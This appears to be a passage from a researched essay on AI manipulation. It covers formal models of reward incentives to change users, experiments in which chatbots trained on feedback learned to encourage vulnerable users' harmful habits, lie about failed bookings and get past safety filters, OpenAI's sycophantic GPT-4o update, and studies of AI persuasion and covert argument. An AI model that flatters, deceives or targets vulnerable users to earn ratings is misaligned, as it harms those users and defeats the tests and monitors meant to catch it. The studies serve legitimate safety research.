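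Adaptive systems pose some difficulty for the argument from welfare, because a program that has tracked someone for months may predict their behavior better than they can. But predicting which message will get a person to walk doesn't establish whether the walk is worth the distress.

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, a chapter of his book on manipulation, Sunstein (2025) warns that a legal right against it could easily be too vague or too broad. He proposes to begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices. He models these prohibitions on the law against theft, which forbids taking people's property by force or by lies, since some manipulators take it by other means. He doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation, but thinks an approximate one will do if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

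One of his targets is "sludge", meaning needless forms, waiting times and other obstacles. Next Big Idea Club's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a summary of the book, gives the example of a service that is effortless to join and exhausting to cancel. The comparison with theft is persuasive there, since the company keeps collecting money from customers who have decided to stop paying. It fits the shaming health assistant much less well, because the assistant takes nothing from its user and may even save them money. A case against it would have to rest on dignity or distress, which are harder for a court to measure than a subscription fee.

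## Why training can produce manipulation: formal models and simulated users

An adaptive system can learn to manipulate people without anyone at the company intending it, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, and manipulative behavior sometimes does. In most philosophical examples of manipulation, by contrast, someone means to steer someone else. Researchers have studied unintended manipulation with formal models and with chatbots trained on simulated users.

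### When changing the user pays

A hypothetical companion app earns one point of reward for every message its user sends. It can give plain, useful replies, which bring in 3 messages every day, or replies that build dependence, for example by hinting that the user's friends don't really understand them. The replies that build dependence put the user off a little and bring in only 2 messages on the first day, but a user who has come to rely on the app sends 5 on every later day.

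Over one day, the plain replies win by 3 messages to 2. Over three days the others win by 12 to 9, and over thirty days by 147 to 90. More generally, suppose that building dependence costs *c* messages on the first day and adds *g* messages on each later day. Over *H* days, it pays when

(H − 1) × g > c

Here *c* is 1 and *g* is 2, so dependence yields more total reward as soon as the system counts two days instead of one. Many learning systems give later rewards less weight, but only a steep discount would change the result. With no end date, dependence yields more in this example whenever a message tomorrow is worth more than a third of a message today.

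The calculation doesn't include whether the user is better off. It would work the same way for a language tutor that bores learners in the first lesson but teaches them enough to enjoy the rest.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this reasoning into a general form. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one situation to another, and one fixed function that gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. A recommender that learns from clicks roughly maximizes

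U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where *s* is the situation and *a* the action. The θₜ at the end means that the person judges each step as they are at that step, after whatever the system has already done to them.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two steps, and from the third step on the system gains by converting him.

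Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem for simple cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon changes the person. The horizon is the number of future steps the system takes into account. The companion app meets the condition because 5 messages a day is more than 3. However, a real system with limited data and imperfect training may never find an optimal policy.

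No single choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Looking only one step ahead, as the contextual bandits in many health apps do, rules out some kinds of influence, since a system can't learn a ten-step plan from one-step training. But it favors influence whose drawbacks come later. Suppose a plain reply from the companion app brings in 3 messages a day, while teasing some shocking news brings in 4 today but annoys the user into sending only 2 on each later day. The teaser beats the plain reply over one day, 4 to 3, but loses over three days, 8 to 9. Clickbait works like this, and Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

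A system may also be optimized over a longer horizon than its training algorithm uses. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies keep retraining and adjusting their systems, and that this outer process can favor long-term strategies. If a company tries several one-step recommenders and keeps the one with the most returning users after a month, it selects for month-long effects, even though each recommender's algorithm optimizes only the next step.

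### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The 2023 paper also identifies four features that a definition of manipulation by software might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not combine them into a single definition, because each is hard to measure and has its own difficulties.

A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal diagram of the training setup, with arrows from the system's decisions to the things they affect and from those to the reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through the user's preferences or mood, the system has an incentive to control them. The companion app has such a path, because its replies affect dependence and dependence affects the number of messages. But training may never lead a system to act on an incentive, and a system can manipulate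 without one. For example, a language model can pick up manipulative phrases by learning to imitate novels and web pages.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues count a software system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behavior affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and takes no responsibility away from its designers. One could test for intent by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether it adapts. If the companion app stopped building dependence once dependence no longer brought in messages, that would suggest it had built dependence to get messages. A definition that doesn't require intent has the drawback of including accidents, such as a harmful message that a system sends once while trying actions at random and never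 repeats.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system and tend to agree when an interviewer suggests that something influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. Like Susser and colleagues, they treat open influence as either persuasion or coercion, so they also don't count open guilt trips as manipulation. They distinguish persuasion from coercion by whether the person accepts the influence.

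Judging harm requires comparing the person with how they would otherwise have been. If the comparison is with their initial state, every change counts as harm, including learning something from the news. Some researchers avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. This definition would include a program that orders math exercises so that students learn more, even though changing what students know is its whole purpose.

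Before releasing a system, a company can look for incentives to manipulate by inspecting the reward and the training data. It needs evidence about the users to judge whether the system's influence is covert or harmful.

### Which preferences count

The rule that a system should do what its user wants can be ambiguous, because the user's wants may change and the system may be what changes them. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Respecting her autonomy could mean following either instruction.

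The case gets worse if the assistant's training rewards Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, which differ in whose judgment counts.

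| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step, as they are then | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
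| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Often allows the system to do nothing |
| Short-sighted | The person now, about the next step only | Produces clickbait |
| Privileged | The version of the person that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become | Often allows the system to do nothing |

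Ordinary training on human ratings most resembles the final objective, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them.

A system judged only by the person's initial preferences can still change the person as a side effect, even though it gains nothing by changing the preferences that count. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is what he wanted at the start.

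The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. It then excludes any policy for which there is an alternative that some version of the person would rate higher and no version would rate lower. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because one version of him never wants to see conspiracy theories and the other always wants to. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result may be a reason to question whether to build the system at all.

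The formal model doesn't show which version of Bob to trust. The numbers could be exactly the same for a piano lesson that a child hates at first and later loves, and many parents would approve of the lesson. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

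One proposed remedy is to measure how a system changes people's preferences and subtract reward for those changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then choose "safe shifts" for comparison, such as no change or the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random.

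The new reward combines how much users engage with the recommended items, how much they would have valued those items under their initial preferences, and how much they would have valued them under the preferences they would have developed after random recommendations. A recommender that makes people love something they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

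Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one spot, where their choices were more predictable. Its engagement score was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted recommender, but its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, that score rose to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30 percent to 5.28, below the short-sighted recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss of engagement slight, but it would matter to a company that depends on advertising.

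The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would benefit the system, so it provides little evidence of how often that happens in practice. The method also assumes a particular link between what people prefer and what they click, and nobody can check this by observing preferences directly. A penalty of this kind also discourages good changes, such as a user discovering a new interest. Choosing the baseline requires a value judgment too. A feed of random items differs from having no feed, and people left to themselves may become more polarized, a change few people would want a system to protect.

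Other remedies aim at the incentive itself. Designers can limit the available actions, as when the developers of the walking app delete the guilt-inducing message. They can also try to train the system as if its outputs had no effect on the user, or ask people what influence they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask its users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account, though the answer may conflict with the company's interests. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change is less useful, because the change itself can lead them to approve, as it would with Bob the conspiracy theorist.

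### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

The formal work leaves open whether ordinary training would find manipulative policies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the central experiment on this question in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been safety-trained, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

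In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and the researchers kept the conversations with the best and worst ratings. Training then made replies like those in the best conversations more likely and those in the worst less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot. The procedure did not refer to manipulation or reward it directly. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected that bad conduct could earn good ratings.

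| Setting | What happens | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user has a problem such as drinking, theft or violent urges, and wants to give in to it | To encourage the user |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
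| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Before this training, the model had shown some harmful behavior in the advice setting and often agreed with users about politics, but otherwise rarely misbehaved. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model. A different training method produced similar results more slowly.

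It isn't plausible that everyone who talks to a chatbot about their drinking would reward it for telling them to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. One group's background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rated harmful encouragement highly. The others seemed independent and rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

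This happens because a chatbot earns the highest reward if it can tell which users to encourage. Encouraging everybody would lose the good ratings of 98 percent of users, and encouraging nobody would lose those of the other 2 percent. Similarly, a small penalty on guilt leads the invented walking app to shame its user only on days when the user is tired.

The researchers decided how the vulnerable users would rate replies, so the experiment can't estimate how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink or steal. It does show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify even a very small group of such people, if they exist and if something in the conversation or a stored profile distinguishes them from other users. Many chatbots now keep such profiles to personalize their replies.

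Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrives at an answer, so these statements are not conclusive evidence of intent. The researchers draw no firm conclusion, but they compare the model's reasoning to the way people find good reasons for what they already want to do.

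### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety data into every round of training, up to 75 percent of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that the chatbot could not learn from them. They tried several versions of this filter, including ones based on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the worst material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that it let through.

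In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, asking, for example, whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking, but a question about the weather can seem like ordinary help. Deleting a message works when an app chooses from a fixed set of messages, but a language model can produce endless variations, and training favors any that earn good ratings and get past the filter.

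Standard tests did not reliably detect the change either. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models public tests of toxic language and of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Scores often changed little, even for models trained on users who all rewarded bad behavior. When only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded it, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding safety data improved some scores but did not remove the harmful behavior.

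The likely reason is that the test questions lacked the cues that set off the behavior. A chatbot that misbehaves only with certain people will pass a test that doesn't include such people. Having another model read the chatbot's conversations worked better when the harm was obvious, but this requires conversations that resemble those in training, which usually only the developer can access.

The experiment used simulated users and very short conversations, with one or two replies from the chatbot. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this did not produce noticeably more harm, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiment therefore offers no evidence for the companion app's strategy of accepting a loss now in order to have a dependent user later. Williams and colleagues likewise say that their chatbots exploited flaws in how users rate replies,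 and did not change the users in a deeper or more lasting way.

They also cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators instead of simulated ones. Training on these evaluators' ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

### Newer models and real users

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a related effect in two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts, simulated audiences of 20 people chose between competing versions, and training then favored the versions they chose. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, according to GPT-4o's checks of the messages. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description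 didn't mention silicone.

Many of the increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The largest was in Qwen's social-media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while the trained model beat the original in 57.5 percent of contests. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14 percent, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The paper's abstract pairs this figure with a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but the sales figure comes from a different training method.

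Winning was also less closely tied to lying than the headline suggests. After training, Llama's social-media posts were more popular and contained less disinformation. One training method made Qwen's sales pitches more misleading, but they sold hardly any better. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3 percent of those pitches, so false claims probably explain little of the preference. The models also received information only about the product, candidate or news story, and none about the reader, so they could not single out vulnerable people.

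Meta has trained a much larger model on ratings from real users, who can attach a heart emoji to replies from its Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get one, and added this prediction to the reward of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

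They then compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight by 28 percent. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the model's helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with the small weight and 16 percent with the larger one, and its safety score fell too.

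Most visibly, the chatbot became more cheerful and kept saying goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. The version with the larger weight used the word about four times as often as the original, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

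By the same mechanism as in the simulations, training produced behavior that earned good ratings but was not what the ratings were meant to measure. Few people would call this behavior manipulation, and a company that wants long conversations gains little from a chatbot that keeps ending them. Han and colleagues also report that their heart-predicting model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and that it sometimes penalized justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. They did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

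### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

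OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user ratings sometimes favor more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

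The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and these changes may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI says that each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, and that it has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but no evidence that memory generally does. Its early assessment includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it supports the view that the ratings contributed but doesn't show how much.

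The safeguards failed in ways that resemble the simulations. The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings would probably do well in them. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

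Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people. The flattery was widespread, which is partly why it took only days to notice. A model that behaved badly with only 2 percent of users would be much harder to catch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 2 percent would have been 10 million people.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term ratings and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help if people tire of flattery, as they tire of clickbait, but it would help less if they come to depend on it, because a dependent user may be satisfied for a long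 time.

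## Experiments on how far AI can persuade and manipulate

Simulated users reward whatever their designers tell them to reward, so they can't show how much a manipulative chatbot would influence a real person. To measure that, researchers ask people for their views, have some of them talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask again. Some experiments also give people a little money and observe what they do with it. Most of these experiments study persuasion in general, and only a few try to isolate manipulation.

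The experiments draw on older ideas from psychology. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people with the time and motivation to think about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments. People who are tired or uninterested rely more on shortcuts, such as how likeable the speaker is or how many arguments there are. Jack Brehm proposed in his 1966 theory of reactance that people who feel pushed tend to resist in order to protect their freedom to choose, which gives a manipulator a reason to hide the pressure. Around 2010, Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles described persuasion profiles, records of the tactics that have worked on a particular person. A shop with such records could show expert endorsements to a customer who defers to experts and best-seller labels to one who follows the crowd.

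### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

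The best-known models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

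The researchers also told the models to use one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both rely on psychological insight and did worse than the bare instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

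So the models persuaded best when they did something that looks like rational persuasion, but the facts they gave were often wrong. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o used the fact-based strategy, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

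One method in these experiments works much like an adaptive system. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a possible reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open Llama models and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points.

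Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using the best combination of model, training, strategy and personal data would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Debate champions and canvassers

A nine-minute conversation with an AI can change how people answer a survey. To test whether good human persuaders might do as well, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with five groups of people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

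| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed their gap with the AI, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

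The AI's advantage came from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' reply length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did only as well as the coached debaters.

It is unclear why making many claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little weight, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is the kind of shortcut that the elaboration likelihood model describes. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for whether the method is manipulative, because people who are swayed by the number of claims rather than by weighing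 each one may not be responding to reasons.

The listeners were poor at filtering out false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied. They were not necessarily careless, since a typical 14-minute conversation with 37 claims left about 23 seconds for each, including time to reply.

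In the last experiment, which used real money, people talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more likely than others to donate from a new bonus. A system that talks to someone every day could renew its influence, but these experiments didn't test repeated conversations on the same issue.

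Opinions are also an imperfect guide to actions, which adaptive intervention systems usually try to change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which models tried to get people to sign real petitions without revealing that aim. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from this work that a model's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act. An app rewarded for what its users do may therefore learn different tactics from one rewarded for what they say they believe.

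### The dispute over personalization

Much of the worry about adaptive systems is that they have information about the person they are talking to. Researchers disagree about whether this information makes messages more persuasive, partly because they have measured different things.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) argues that generative AI can make messages more persuasive by tailoring them to the reader. In the first two experiments, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for someone enthusiastic and outgoing and one for someone quiet and reserved. Participants compared the two ads and then filled in a personality questionnaire. Among the 471 people in the larger experiment, more extraverted people tended to prefer the extraverted ad, though the relationship was modest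 (a standardized coefficient of 0.29). The coefficients were 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, and there was no effect for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities made no detectable difference.

These two experiments show which ad a person prefers, but someone can prefer the quiet ad to the loud one and still have no interest in an iPhone. The alternative was also always an ad for the opposite kind of person, so the result combines the benefit of a good match with the drawback of a bad one. It doesn't show whether the matched ad works better than a good ad written for everyone. Matz and colleagues used other measures in their later experiments, and conclude from the whole series that tailored messages have more influence than untailored ones.

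*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports a similar result for politics. In two samples, of 440 and 804 people, participants rated real Facebook ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness to experience. These ratings, too, measure how persuasive an ad seemed, which may differ from how far it changed people's minds.

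The strongest evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive in conversation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In 600 short debates, 900 people argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

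In a direct comparison, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), based on 150 debates of each kind. On issues people felt strongly about, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 over humans was no longer significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion in a far larger sample and found that personalization had a much smaller effect. They tested putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training the model on personalized conversations, and using personal data to select replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5 percent, and no method added more than one point.

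The results may be compatible. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had room for few arguments, and knowing the opponent could help it choose them. A model that can make dozens of claims has less need to choose, because one of them will probably suit the listener. No experiment has directly tested this explanation, and chance could also explain some of the difference, since small samples give less stable estimates.

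All of these studies used fairly fixed facts about people, such as their age, personality or politics. Those facts helped only a little, but knowing that someone is tired today, as the invented walking app does, might help more. None of the experiments built up a persuasion profile by watching how the same person reacted to different tactics over time.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most persuasion experiments pay participants to discuss a topic with a chatbot that stays on it, though they might never raise that topic in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform to study what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes and it quietly argues a political case.

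Researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used an AI assistant for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

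The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. By this measure, eight weeks of covert argument moved 1 percent of people, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and one open conversation moved 21 percent. On the full scale, the effect of the covert arguments was just large enough to be significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned.

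The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the topic because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent. Basic income came up in an average of two or three conversations per person in the covert group, and a typical one included about 54 words on it. That is roughly 100 to 160 words in eight weeks, fewer than the 212 words in the single open conversation.

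Limited exposure to the covert arguments explains only part of the result. Among people who encountered them because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of open persuasion. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings encountered about twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their opinions did not change more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be a weak form of persuasion.

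The comparison also favors open persuasion because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some people had last encountered the covert arguments weeks before. For people who had an opening for such an argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison is not randomized, but it suggests that some of the influence had worn off by the survey.

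Participants in the covert group partly noticed the persuasion. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they had not used it any less during the eight weeks. If a company pushed harder, more people would probably notice, as reactance theory would predict, although these participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content.

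This result is reassuring about the threat of a company secretly adding a line to its chatbot's instructions to shift political opinion. It is less reassuring about adaptive systems whose goal concerns the app itself, which have more chances to pursue it. Users rarely mention basic income to an assistant, but a companion app designed to keep users from leaving has an opportunity whenever someone says goodbye, and a fitness app can bring up exercise every day without surprising anyone. The assistant in this experiment also didn't learn from what worked. Velez and colleagues gave it deliberately restrained instructions, which stayed the same for eight weeks.

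### The Google DeepMind experiments

A chatbot that argues a case, even covertly, may give good reasons for it. To study manipulation more directly, researchers need to separate the tactics a chatbot uses from the effects it has. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Most of them work at Google, which made the model.

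Process harm is the wrong done by trying to get around a person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm occurs if the person then believes or does something against their own interests. If a chatbot tells a user that all her neighbors have signed a petition, without knowing whether they have, it does process harm even if she doesn't believe it. If she signs and later regrets it, there is outcome harm as well.

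Propensity, the measure of process harm, is how often the model uses manipulative tactics. Efficacy, the measure of outcome harm, is how far people change their beliefs or behavior after talking to the model. Akbulut and colleagues call this persuasive efficacy because a conversation can contain good arguments as well as manipulative ones, and the measure can't separate their effects.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In public policy, they rated their support for a particular national policy. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

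About a third of the participants then had a conversation of at least five exchanges with a model that had a covert goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, which was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The rest read a set of cards that favored one side, without talking to an AI.

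Afterwards, participants gave their views again and had two chances to act on them. In public policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and invest a $1 bonus. In health, they could ask for advice and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

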